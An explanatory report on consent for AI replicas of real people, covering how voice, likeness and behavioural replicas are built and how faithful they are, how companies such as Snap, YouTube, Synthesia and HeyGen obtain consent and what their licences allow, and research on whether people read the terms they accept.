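# Consent for AI replicas of real people

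## What is an AI replica of a person, and what is it made from?

An AI replica of a person is a reusable AI system that produces new speech, images or responses in the manner of one identifiable person. It is also called a digital replica, digital twin or clone. Some replicas copy a voice, some a face in motion, and some the way a person writes or answers questions. Video makers use them to correct a narration by typing instead of recording again, people with a degenerative illness use them to keep their own voice, and companies use them as presenters in training films. Other replicas draft their owner's email or answer surveys in place of the people they copy, and some are chatbots that imitate someone who has died.

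All AI replicas of people start from material that a real person produced. Whether the builder needs that person's consent, and what counts as consent, depends on the country and the kind of material. The law treats a recorded voice quite differently from an archive of messages, for example. Someone who agrees to a replica is also agreeing to sentences that nobody has written yet, so they can't look at what they agreed to as they could with a photograph.

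*Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026), a law-journal article on consumer products, defines a replica by four features. A replica refers to a real, identifiable person and purports to stand in for them, though it need not be realistic enough to fool anyone. It persists, so its holder can store it, copy it, update it and use it somewhere new. It works without the person acting live, so it can talk while they sleep. It also generates new output by applying what it has learned about the person to prompts they never saw.

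These features exclude a deepfake in the sense of a single faked clip, because it produces nothing beyond that clip, although whoever made it may have a replica that can make another. They also exclude a filter or an animated avatar that follows its user's movements, because it needs the user to be there, moving. A general language model lacks the first feature because it has learned from text by millions of people and does not answer as any one of them. It can easily become a replica, though, since the replicas described below are general models plus something about one person. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline case, in which a clinic short of data on one patient may fill the gaps with data on similar patients, then treat the output as if it revealed this patient's mind.

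### Building a voice and a talking likeness

A voice replica starts with a speech model that engineers have already trained to turn text into speech, using thousands of hours of recordings of other people. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the makers of a commercial Turkish system, describes two ways of adding a particular person's voice to such a model.

The quick way produces what vendors call an instant clone. Every time a user types a sentence, the system gives the model that sentence and a short recording of the person, and the model speaks the sentence in the recorded voice. Nothing in the model changes. Alania-2 accepts recordings of 3 to 30 seconds. Its makers measured likeness by comparing voiceprints, which are numerical summaries of how a voice sounds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between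 0.64 and 0.67 with twenty to thirty seconds.

The other way is fine-tuning, which means further training on the person's own speech. Alania-2 needs one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of computing for this. Fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file of extra settings that the shared model loads whenever someone asks for that voice. In a test with four speakers, the adapter raised likeness from 0.66 to 0.77. ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning, asks for one to three minutes of audio for an instant clone and thirty minutes to about three hours for a fine-tuned one. The adapter matters for consent because it is separate from the recordings. Saygili and colleagues delete the uploaded recordings seven days after training, but this does not remove the adapter.

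Even the quick method can confuse listeners. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, using two short recordings of each. In one test, 304 people judged whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. The median listener thought a clone and its original were the same person in 83% of pairs, compared with 11% for pairs of different but similar-sounding people. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some clips were artificial, recognised a clone as AI-generated 61% of the time. They did better with longer clips, and most clips lasted only a few seconds, so clones might be easier to detect in a long phone call. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, likewise found clones realistic, but not more human-sounding than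 real people. Other researchers had reported that AI-generated faces looked more human than real ones.

A talking likeness adds the face and its movement. A video model can produce only limited animation from one photograph, but several photographs or a few minutes of footage let it learn how the person's face and body move. Some services record the person reading scripted sentences to the camera so that the system can model the face during speech. A user then types a script, a voice replica speaks it, and the video model renders the face with matching lip movements. Binker Cosen describes the product as a reusable presenter that can deliver new scripts on demand. Newer models produce picture and sound together and need very little recorded speech. In the experiments in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), likeness stopped improving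 at about four seconds of reference audio.

People who upload a recording or sit for a camera know they are giving a voice or a face, but they may not notice what else they reveal. According to research reviewed in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, software can estimate stress, emotion, age, sex and some personality traits from speech. Image tools often capture posture, body shape and clothing along with the face. Voiceprints and face geometry are also biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person, though each law defines the term differently.

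### Building a replica of how someone thinks and writes

The third kind of replica is built from behavioural data, meaning records of what a person writes, says, chooses and does, such as messages, interview answers, clicks and keystrokes. Bonagiri and colleagues call the more ambitious versions cognitive digital twins. They distinguish these from recommender systems, which predict things like which film someone will pick next. A cognitive twin models what the person believes, how they decide or what might persuade them, and somebody then acts on the result.

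The simplest way to build a replica is to put information about the person in a language model's prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on topics ranging from childhood to experiences of arrest. To simulate one of them, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, told it to imitate the person, and asked it a question. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, did the same with each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. Such a replica consists of a text file and an instruction, so a newer model can improve it without the person doing anything. Park and colleagues held their interviews in mid-2024, and the latest version of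 their study uses the same transcripts with Claude Opus 5.5, which did not exist when the participants agreed to take part.

A longer record will not always fit into a prompt, and then the system has to search it. The lead author of Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), *Who are you?*, built a replica of himself in this way:

1. He exported 434,085 messages from six services, covering 2013 to 2024 (other people had written about 61% of them).
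2. He took a 120-question personality test, described his own writing habits, and spent an hour on a 2,400-word autobiography.
3. Software cut the messages into short chunks and indexed them by meaning.
4. Whenever a new line arrived in a chat, the system looked up the fifty chunks closest to the conversation, added the test results, style notes and autobiography, and asked a general model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for a reply.

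This took no training at all, and each call to the model cost about four cents.

Replicas can also be made by fine-tuning a model, often on data from more people than the one being copied. Park and colleagues tested an open model that had learned from other participants' interviews and answers how such material relates to survey responses. The model then received the interview and survey answers of someone it had not trained on. Training on other people's data improved each person's replica.

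The gap between what people think they are giving and what they actually give is wider with behavioural data than with a voice. In a sample of 200 participants, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can guess whether they have a boss at work. Two hours of talk isn't necessary either. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An interview is at least a deliberate act with a beginning and an end, whereas someone who sent a message in 2013 meant it only as a message.

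### How faithful the copies are

Park and colleagues tested their replicas on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, and on a personality inventory and five economic games with real money. They excluded the answers the replicas had to predict from the model's input. Because people's own answers vary, the participants repeated all the tests two weeks later, and their consistency between the two attempts serves as the benchmark for the replicas.

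| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in money games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The same people, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The fine-tuned model reached 75.2% on the survey. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, a figure that still circulates. That figure is the replica's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, which makes replicas look more accurate. Dividing the newest averages in the same way gives about 92% for the best prompted replica, but it also gives about 75% for a method that uses no personal data and always picks the sample's most common answer (59.3% before dividing). The best prompted replica's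 raw gain over that method, about 13 points, is a better guide to how much the personal data helped, and it is a substantial gain on attitudes. In the games, the personal data didn't help, and the replicas came no closer to people's choices than guessing the average would have.

Peng and colleagues reported much less favorable results. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on matters such as hiring algorithms and sharing news articles, and compared people's responses with those of their twins. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, twins with the full personal record scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only demographic facts and 0.734 for the model with no personal data. People who gave higher answers had only a weak tendency to have twins who did the same, with an average correlation of 0.20. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164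 outcomes, and their answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented.

The models may explain part of the difference, since Peng and colleagues mostly used the older GPT-4.1. But they tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and no setup got the correlation above 0.232. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly asked about politics, religion, family and work, which come up constantly in a life-story interview, while Peng and colleagues put people and twins into situations that the personal record barely covered. The failure in the money games fits this explanation.

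Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game to test whether a replica could pass for someone among friends, which questionnaires do not show. A judge chats by text with two hidden players and has to say which one is a particular person the judge knows. Twenty friends of the lead author took part, without knowing that an AI was involved. When the AI played the author and a friend tried to impersonate him, judges took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the AI faced the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither rate is distinguishable from chance, since random guessing would give splits at least that uneven about a third and a quarter of the time (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). So the game has not shown that the AI imitates the author better than a friend does, or that judges can tell it from the author. Still, 14 of the 20 friends said afterwards that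 they had not suspected an AI, even though the system was built on a model Google has since deprecated. The main giveaway was exaggeration, such as too many emojis and a catchphrase that came too early. One judge called the AI incompetent and got no reaction, where the author would have pushed back.

A replica that talks like a person does not necessarily judge others as that person would. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AI twins of 710 people who had met strangers on video calls, then simulated those first conversations between the twins. The simulated conversations predicted how much the real pairs liked each other nearly as well as transcripts of the real calls did (correlations of 0.28 and 0.32). But the twins' own ratings identified which of the two people liked the other more in only 53 to 54% of pairs, and training the twins to talk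 more like their owners made the predictions worse. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that older models were also uneven, doing best on word choice and opinions and worst on tone and memory.

### What a good or a bad copy means for the person

A good replica can be used to say or do things the person would have refused to. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the audio was paid $150. A behavioural replica that predicts a person's answers well can also expose answers the person chose not to give, because an insurer or an employer can question the replica instead of the person.

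An inaccurate replica does harm when someone trusts it. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a designer whose work twin accepts deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made. They also imagine a patient who says that involving his family would hurt him, while the clinic's model of him predicts that it would help. Peng and colleagues found that their twins rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive than the people themselves did, so anyone who consulted the twins about privacy would infer more permission than those people had given.

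Replicas are also more accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Park and colleagues found that those gaps shrank when the model received interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts alone. This is encouraging, but it means that the people whom replicas misrepresent most have to disclose more about themselves to get an accurate one.

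### Signing and choosing

Permission to build a replica can be opt-in, where nothing happens until the person says yes, or opt-out, where the replica can be built unless the person says no, so silence counts as agreement. Even an opt-in rule can be met by fine-print consent, where the person clicks "accept" on long standard terms and permission to copy them is one clause among many. Consent is meaningful only if the person understood what the company would make and do, and could have refused without serious loss.

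When someone creates a replica, companies mostly check who is agreeing. Binker Cosen lists checks such as one-time codes and recordings of users reading an acknowledgement aloud. For a fine-tuned voice, Alania-2 requires the speaker to read out a random sentence within fifteen minutes and compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. In a test on 13 people, this check wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and wrongly accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed.

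A live check of that sort is good evidence that the right person was present and said the words, but not that they knew an adapter can outlast their recordings, that a model can infer answers they never gave, or that next year's model may make a better copy from the same file. A signature can be valid without any of that knowledge. Meaningful consent must also be voluntary, and an employee who understands every term may still sign if refusing would mean losing their job.

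## How do companies ask for consent, and what do their terms allow?

Consumer services get permission to copy people in four main ways. They infer it from acceptance of general terms, turn a feature on by default and let users opt out, show a separate notice about biometric data, or record the person agreeing aloud. Many services use more than one. Someone who reads a consent script to a camera has usually also accepted general terms, and those terms often allow more than the script mentions.

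### From general terms to a recorded statement

Accepting general terms takes almost no effort. Under Snap's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in September 2026, anyone who uses Snapchat agrees to the whole contract. The contract treats everything a user puts into the app's AI features, and everything those features produce, as content that Snap may use. This kind of acceptance proves that someone used an account, but it is no evidence of who they were or whether they knew about the AI clause.

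A default-on setting applies without any action from the user, though the user can turn it off. YouTube, for example, stores what people type into its AI video tools, and what the tools produce, unless the user changes a setting. If a user leaves such a setting on, the company can't tell from that whether they approve of it or never found the menu.

A company can ask for consent to copy a person's face or voice in a biometric notice shown on its own screen. Uare.ai builds what it calls an Individual AI, which imitates how its owner speaks, responds and looks. In its *Biometric Notice & Consent* (2026), the company commits to telling users in writing what biometric data it will collect, why and for how long, and then getting their opt-in consent, typically with a tick box. It wrote the notice partly to comply with biometric privacy laws in Illinois and other US states. Ticking this box is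 better evidence that a person knew about the copying than accepting general terms, because the screen deals with one subject and the person had to act. It doesn't prove that they read the notice, even though anyone who ticks the box also acknowledges having read it. It also doesn't prove that the person at the keyboard is the person in the recordings, which Uare.ai has to check separately.

A recorded statement requires the most from the person giving consent. D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* describes a typical procedure at a company that sells AI presenters. The person reads a statement to a webcam, including a passcode shown on the screen. D-ID then compares a transcript with the script and the face with the one in the avatar footage, and checks the voice. It does not accept uploaded recordings. HeyGen, a rival, lets a user make an avatar of somebody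 else, but its *Recording your consent video* states that the other person must record the consent themselves, for instance by scanning a code with their phone.

Such a recording ties the consent to the right person, but how well it shows that they knew what they were agreeing to depends on the sentence they speak. Pictory's *What is the consent footage needed to create an avatar clone*, a help page from a video company that offers HeyGen's avatars, gives wording in which the speaker states their name and allows HeyGen "to use the footage of me to build a HeyGen Avatar" for its platform. The sentence doesn't specify who will write the avatar's scripts, whether the footage will train other models, or how long the avatar will exist.

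Synthesia, another seller of AI presenters, asks for a little more. Its *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires speakers to make clear that they understand the avatar can generate videos, and it lets moderators reject a recording in which the person seems confused or coerced. This is a useful safeguard, but moderators can hardly detect pressure from before the recording. D-ID saves a consent recording to the account and lets the user reuse it for later avatars, so one statement can cover avatars that nobody had planned when the person recorded it.

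### Testing the checks

Many voice-cloning services simply take the user's word that the speaker has agreed, as Alania-2 does for instant clones.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, assessed six voice-cloning companies. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Consumer Reports' own summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported the results for each company. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the user to tick a box. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the researchers got past this by playing audio from a computer. Descript's requirement of a specific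 spoken consent statement worked best, although an impostor could fake the statement with a clone from another service.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* pointed out that the assessment was small, relied partly on companies' own reports, and got no reply from some companies. These limits weaken any comparison of how the companies handle customers' data. They matter much less for the cloning attempts, because a single success shows that a check can fail.

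Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken consent statement, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). If the words change every time, an impostor can't play an old recording, though they could still type the new words into another cloning service. The company also has to check that the speaker says the words, and Speechify, one of the six, apparently still does not. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published the results of its own tests of Speechify, which UCLA law students had helped to prepare. Speechify now showed users a script to read aloud, but it accepted any speech. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file, and then only had to tick the box. The testers cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message of the New Hampshire calls. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026)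 argues one side, since it urges regulators to act against Speechify, but its description of the checks is based on accounts the testers opened and screenshots of what they saw.

### The words of a licence

Most general terms include a licence, which is permission to use something that the user continues to own. Snap's US terms contain two. One covers everything a user creates or submits, including private material. The other adds broader rights over public content, such as public stories and videos on Spotlight, the app's public video feed. Suppose a user posts a public video of herself talking. The words of the two licences have these effects:

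| Word | What it adds | Which content |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Snap can use the video in any country | All |
| Royalty-free | Snap owes her nothing for any use, however much it earns | All |
| Sub-licensable | Snap can give other companies permission to use the video without asking her | All |
| Transferable | Snap can pass the licence itself to another company, such as a buyer of the business | All |
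| Perpetual | The permission has no end date | Public only |
| Irrevocable | She cannot cancel the permission | Public only |

A "perpetual" permission has no end date, but the user might still be able to cancel it unless it is also "irrevocable". Snap's public licence also gives permission directly to other users and to the company's business partners, so a firm the user has never heard of can still hold that permission after the user's account is gone.

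Both licences cover the name, image, likeness and voice of anyone featured in the content, including friends who appear in a user's video. Under the general licence, Snap may use content to operate, promote and improve its services and to research and develop new ones. The public licence also permits "derivative works", meaning new works based on the original. Neither licence mentions building a replica of the user. A company could argue that the broad, vague wording allows one, though hardly anyone posting a video would think they had agreed to that.

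The wording has also widened slightly. Under Snap's terms of February 2024, the company could pass rights in users' content to its service providers solely to provide the services. The 2026 version reads "providing and improving". The two added words let service providers use the content for product development, but a regular user could easily miss them.

Snap's My Selfie feature is much closer to a replica. A user supplies a few selfies, and the app then lets the user, their friends and Snap generate new pictures of that user. In September 2024, 404 Media's *Snapchat Reserves the Right to Use AI-Generated Images of Your Face* reported that the feature's terms let Snap put the user's likeness in advertisements. A setting called "See My Selfie in Ads" was on by default.

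Snapchat's clause was narrower than many headlines suggested. AI News' *Disable Snapchat's AI Selfie Ads* quoted it as allowing the user's likeness to appear, without payment, in personalised ads "visible only to you". Snap said that advertisers had no access to My Selfie data, according to TechRadar's *Stop Snapchat using your new AI Selfie in ads*. Malwarebytes' *Snapchat wants to put your AI-generated face in its ads* (2024) reported that a spokesperson had told 404 Media that the terms reserved the right to offer such advertising in the future, and that users could turn the setting off at any time. But 404 Media had found a Reddit post showing someone's likeness in an ad aimed at that person.

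Snapchat displayed a pop-up stating that My Selfie powered experiences "that feature you, including ads", according to PetaPixel's *Snapchat Can Use Images of Your Face in Ads* (2024). The security company Malwarebytes complained that permission hidden in a privacy policy is not real consent, which was not quite fair to Snap given the pop-up. But Snap's consent request was weak because one tap covered both the feature and the ads, so a user who wanted the pictures without the advertising had to accept both and then find the right setting.

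The sections of Snap's 2026 terms on content rights and AI features do not mention My Selfie. They treat AI-generated images as content under the general licence, which allows Snap to use a person's likeness to promote its services and has no rule that only that person may see the result. Whether the 2024 limit still applies depends on any separate terms for My Selfie, which would become part of the contract and override the general terms where the two conflict.

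### What the promises cover

Companies that build replicas as their main product, or as a distinct feature, tend to make more specific promises. YouTube lets users create an avatar from recordings of their face and voice, then generate videos with it. Synthesia's customers can do the same from a sample recording, and the process also creates a voice clone automatically, as Diaz-Gomes, in *How do I create my Personal Avatar?*, explains. The main terms of these two services and of Uare.ai compare as follows:

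| | YouTube avatars | Synthesia | Uare.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Face and voice recordings, and data derived from them | A sample and a consent recording, with face or voice measurements from both | Voiceprints and face measurements |
| Use for training | Recordings do not train generative models, "except to address abuse or harm" | Synthesia may use avatars to improve its service | Biometric data do not train shared models |
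| Sharing | Whatever Google's privacy policy permits, but no sale of recordings | Vendors, and anyone the customer chooses; no sale of biometric data | Service providers; no sale of biometric data |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the avatar, or after three years without use | As long as the avatar is available; usually minutes for the identity check | Until the user deletes the replica, or at most three years after last use |
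| Other documents that apply | Google's privacy policy, YouTube's terms | Customer contract, user terms, acceptable use policy | Privacy policy, terms of service |

These promises are worth having, but each depends on how its terms are defined. YouTube's promise about training covers "your recordings", meaning the original face and voice recordings. Its general rules for AI features also apply to avatars, and they let Google use prompts and outputs to develop its "machine-learning technologies". An avatar's output is a video of the user's face speaking in the user's voice. Google could therefore keep the original recordings out of generative training and still learn from the videos made with them. Human reviewers, including outside contractors, may also look at outputs. YouTube first disconnects the material from the user's account, but this hides a person's identity less well in a video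 of their face than in a typed prompt.

Uare.ai promises not to train shared models on biometric information, which it defines as voiceprints, face measurements and similar data. The definition excludes the photos, videos and audio from which the company takes those measurements. The privacy policy treats them as ordinary user content, so the tick box on the biometric notice doesn't settle what the company may do with them. The notice also doesn't cover what users write or tell the system so that it can answer as they would. An Individual AI needs this material as well as biometric data, but only the biometric data has its own consent form.

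With Synthesia, control over a person's recording and videos depends largely on who the customer is. Synthesia's *Customer Terms of Service* treat an individual who signs up alone as the customer, although the company intends its service for organisations. If somebody else holds the account, that account holder is the sample recording's controller in European terms, meaning the party that decides why and how personal data are used. Synthesia controls only the recording that verifies the person's identity, according to its *Privacy Policy*. The customer also owns the finished videos, and Synthesia's *User Terms of Service* advise people to find out how the customer plans to use an avatar before they agree. The same terms cap Synthesia's total liability to them at $100, where the law allows. Even after a careful recorded consent, the customer could therefore use the avatar in ways that neither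 the recording nor Synthesia's own policy describes.

Synthesia's licence over avatars is comparatively modest. It is worldwide but non-exclusive, so the customer can still give others permission. It also lasts for a limited term, so a business can evidently sell avatars without claiming permanent rights over people's faces. Synthesia may use avatars only as reasonably necessary for purposes such as providing, maintaining and improving the service. It rules out using customers' usage data to create AI models that it could offer separately. In the same document, the company takes an "unlimited, irrevocable, perpetual" licence over customers' suggestions for improving the product.

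At HeyGen, users' choice about training may depend on where they live. HeyGen's *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024, updated May 2026) reserves the right to train its models on users' videos and face measurements with their consent. American users can refuse and still make an avatar. For Europe, HeyGen relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, and gives users a right to object. It promises to ask for explicit consent only where the training uses biometric data to identify someone. But the notice also refers to European training data "where consent is provided", so a European reader can't easily tell whether HeyGen will ask first or wait for an objection. D-ID's biometric policy of December 2024 ruled out any use of biometric information for training.

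### YouTube's likeness detection

When a company's terms incorporate a broad policy by reference, that policy can cast doubt on a narrower promise the company has made. This happened with YouTube's likeness detection, a tool meant to protect people from unauthorised replicas. It searches newly uploaded videos for an enrolled person's face and flags those that AI may have altered or generated, so that the person can ask for their removal. YouTube needs a good record of the person's face to do this, and that record could also help someone make replicas.

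As YouTube described the sign-up process in mid-2026, people had to agree that it could use biometric technology to search for their likeness, then provide a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube made a template of the face from this video and from images in the person's own uploads. The tool could only search for faces at the time, but the agreement also covered the sound in those uploads, so people were consenting to a voice search that YouTube had not yet launched.

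YouTube introduced its deepfake tracking tool in October 2025 and soon began extending it to more than 3 million creators. That December, CNBC's *YouTube's new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025) reported a dispute over what creators were agreeing to. YouTube had tied the tool to Google's general privacy policy, which lets Google use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features". Experts told CNBC that this allowed Google to train AI on creators' biometric data.

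Two of them ran companies that sell likeness protection, so they had a commercial interest. Luke Arrigoni, who heads Loti, worried that YouTube would store a person's name with their facial measurements, which could help someone create a synthetic version of that person. Dan Neely, who runs Vermillio, warned that people who give away control of their likeness may never get it back. Neither would recommend that clients sign up.

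YouTube replied that Google had never used creators' biometric data to train AI models. A spokesperson said YouTube used the data only to verify identity and run the tool, as its help pages had stated since the launch. The company was reviewing the wording of the sign-up form but would not change the policy.

The sentence the critics relied on doesn't plainly allow Google to train on verification videos, because it concerns public content and creators don't publish those videos. But YouTube made its narrow promise on a help page, while a much broader policy also covered the tool. A company's account of what it has done so far doesn't limit what it may do later, and creators could not be sure whether the promise or the policy would prevail if Google's plans changed.

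The 2026 wording is clearer. YouTube now offers a separate, optional tick box that lets it use people's face and voice templates to improve its likeness detection models, and they can untick it later. For everyone else, YouTube uses the verification video only to check identity and set up the tool. YouTube also states that it does not use the sign-up data to train Google's generative AI models "without your consent". That exception is open to interpretation, because the help page has no tick box for generative training and doesn't explain what would count as consent to it. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* made the same promise without the exception.

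In May 2026 YouTube began expanding the tool to anyone aged 18 or over, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). YouTube keeps the face video, the person's legal name and the template for up to three years after their last sign-in, unless they withdraw. Some creators remained uneasy, including one who had been "100% on board, up until the ID upload".

For people who already publish a lot of video, those videos may matter more than the short verification clip. CNBC reported that Google trained Veo 3, a video generator, on some of the more than 20 billion videos on YouTube. The training videos could include several hundred hours of Mikhail Varshavski, a doctor with 14 million subscribers who uses likeness detection to review dozens of manipulated videos a week. However, YouTube lets each creator decide whether to opt in to training by outside companies.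 Millions have opted in, with no promise of payment.

### Permission to reuse conversations

Conversations with AI assistants are behavioural data too. Training a general model on them does not copy any one user, but someone could build a replica from a user's long chat history, just as they could from an archive of messages. Companies usually get permission to reuse chats through general terms and default settings.

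In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They coded by hand what the companies disclosed about collecting, keeping and training on chats. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had asked users to opt in, but in August 2025 it announced a change to opt-out. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

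The companies also differed in how long they kept conversations. Anthropic kept them for five years, or for 30 days if the user had opted out of training. Google kept them for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. Even without these details, the way someone describes an illness or a family quarrel can identify them.

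Four of the companies also offered personalisation, in which the assistant remembers details about a user between conversations. This comes closer to a model of one person than general training does. Microsoft and OpenAI turned it on by default, and Microsoft's assistant recalled details including a user's name, interests and goals.

Users had to look well beyond the main privacy policy to learn all this. For OpenAI alone, King and colleagues read six documents, including four FAQ pages. They found that nearly every company's linked documents described practices that its main policy left out. Companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to these other pages.

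The study examined companies' written policies, which may not match what the companies did. The researchers also had to interpret a lot of vague language. When a company wrote that it "may" use a type of data for training, they assumed it did unless the company said otherwise, so they may have overestimated some uses. Policies have probably changed since the study, and several changed during it.

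Business customers mostly got better terms. OpenAI, for example, did not train on organisations' data unless they explicitly opted in. King and colleagues recommend the same rule for consumers, along with filters that remove personal information from chats by default.

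## Do people understand what they accept?

Someone can accept a company's terms without knowing what they have agreed to. They may not have read the terms, or they may have misunderstood them. Even if they understood the terms, they may not be able to foresee what the company or its customers will do with the replica.

Researchers have studied for years whether people read and understand what they accept, but mostly on websites, apps and cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors for permission to track them. There seems to be no published test of what people understand when they accept terms for a voice clone, an avatar or a digital twin. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) asked people who do small paid tasks online about digital twins that could answer surveys for them. About 52% felt excited by the idea, but the questions covered topics like comfort, trust and pay, and didn't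 test what the workers understood.

### Not reading

In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The typical policy on 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, or about ten minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. Audience figures for March 2008 suggested that the average user visited about 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by twelve would count a favourite site twelve times, so the researchers scaled the totals down, using the overlap between the sites people visited in different weeks:

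- At work: 59 × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 sites a year
- At home: 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 sites a year
- Together: 1,462 sites × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours

This comes to 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Lower and higher assumptions give 181 and 304 hours a year, and skimming each policy for one answer would take 154 hours. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its calculation. The number of sites is the least reliable input, because nobody had good data for a whole year. Both policies and browsing have also changed since 2008.

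The estimate explains why people habitually click "accept", but it applies less well to replicas, because someone who makes a single avatar has only one company's documents to read, which might take an hour or two. But people seem to keep the habit even when they have only one service to consider.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74% chose a quick-join option that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone had to open the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but half the students left them within 14 seconds. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child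 as payment. 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 or over, and replaced the clause about a child with one about a kidney. Of these participants, 83% accepted the terms. When asked about concerns, only four people mentioned the kidney, and one mentioned a clause in the privacy policy that let NameDrop switch on users' cameras and microphones. The researchers assumed that people who didn't mention a clause hadn't noticed it. This may exaggerate the result a little, since someone could notice the kidney clause and take it for a joke. But the median participant spent 32 seconds on 4,741 words, so most can't have read far.

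People might also be less careful with an invented network than with a real one. However, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 users of real software companies' sites in 2007, and fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

People's accounts of their own reading are not very reliable. The older participants recalled spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined. An acknowledgement like the one in Uare.ai's tick box is therefore weak evidence that someone read what they accepted.

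Sometimes people never get the chance to read the clause that allows their replica. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors. One described an audiobook contract with an attachment, seen and signed only by the publisher, that allowed the publisher to replicate the narrator's voice.

### Reading without understanding

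Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of comprehension in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the same privacy policy in one of six designs, scrolled to the end, and answered six questions without looking back. Parents needed five correct answers to pass. In three of the designs, parents could agree to the policy only if they passed, and those who failed could review the material and try once more.

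| Design | Passed first time | Passed by the end | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | One attempt only | 17% |
| Key points highlighted | 19% | One attempt only | 19% |
| Highlighted, in six timed pages | 31% | One attempt only | 25% |
| Highlighted, with explanations | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| Highlighted, with explanations, in six timed pages | 15% | 44% | 44% |
| Plain text, then a slide summary | 42% | 54% | 31% |

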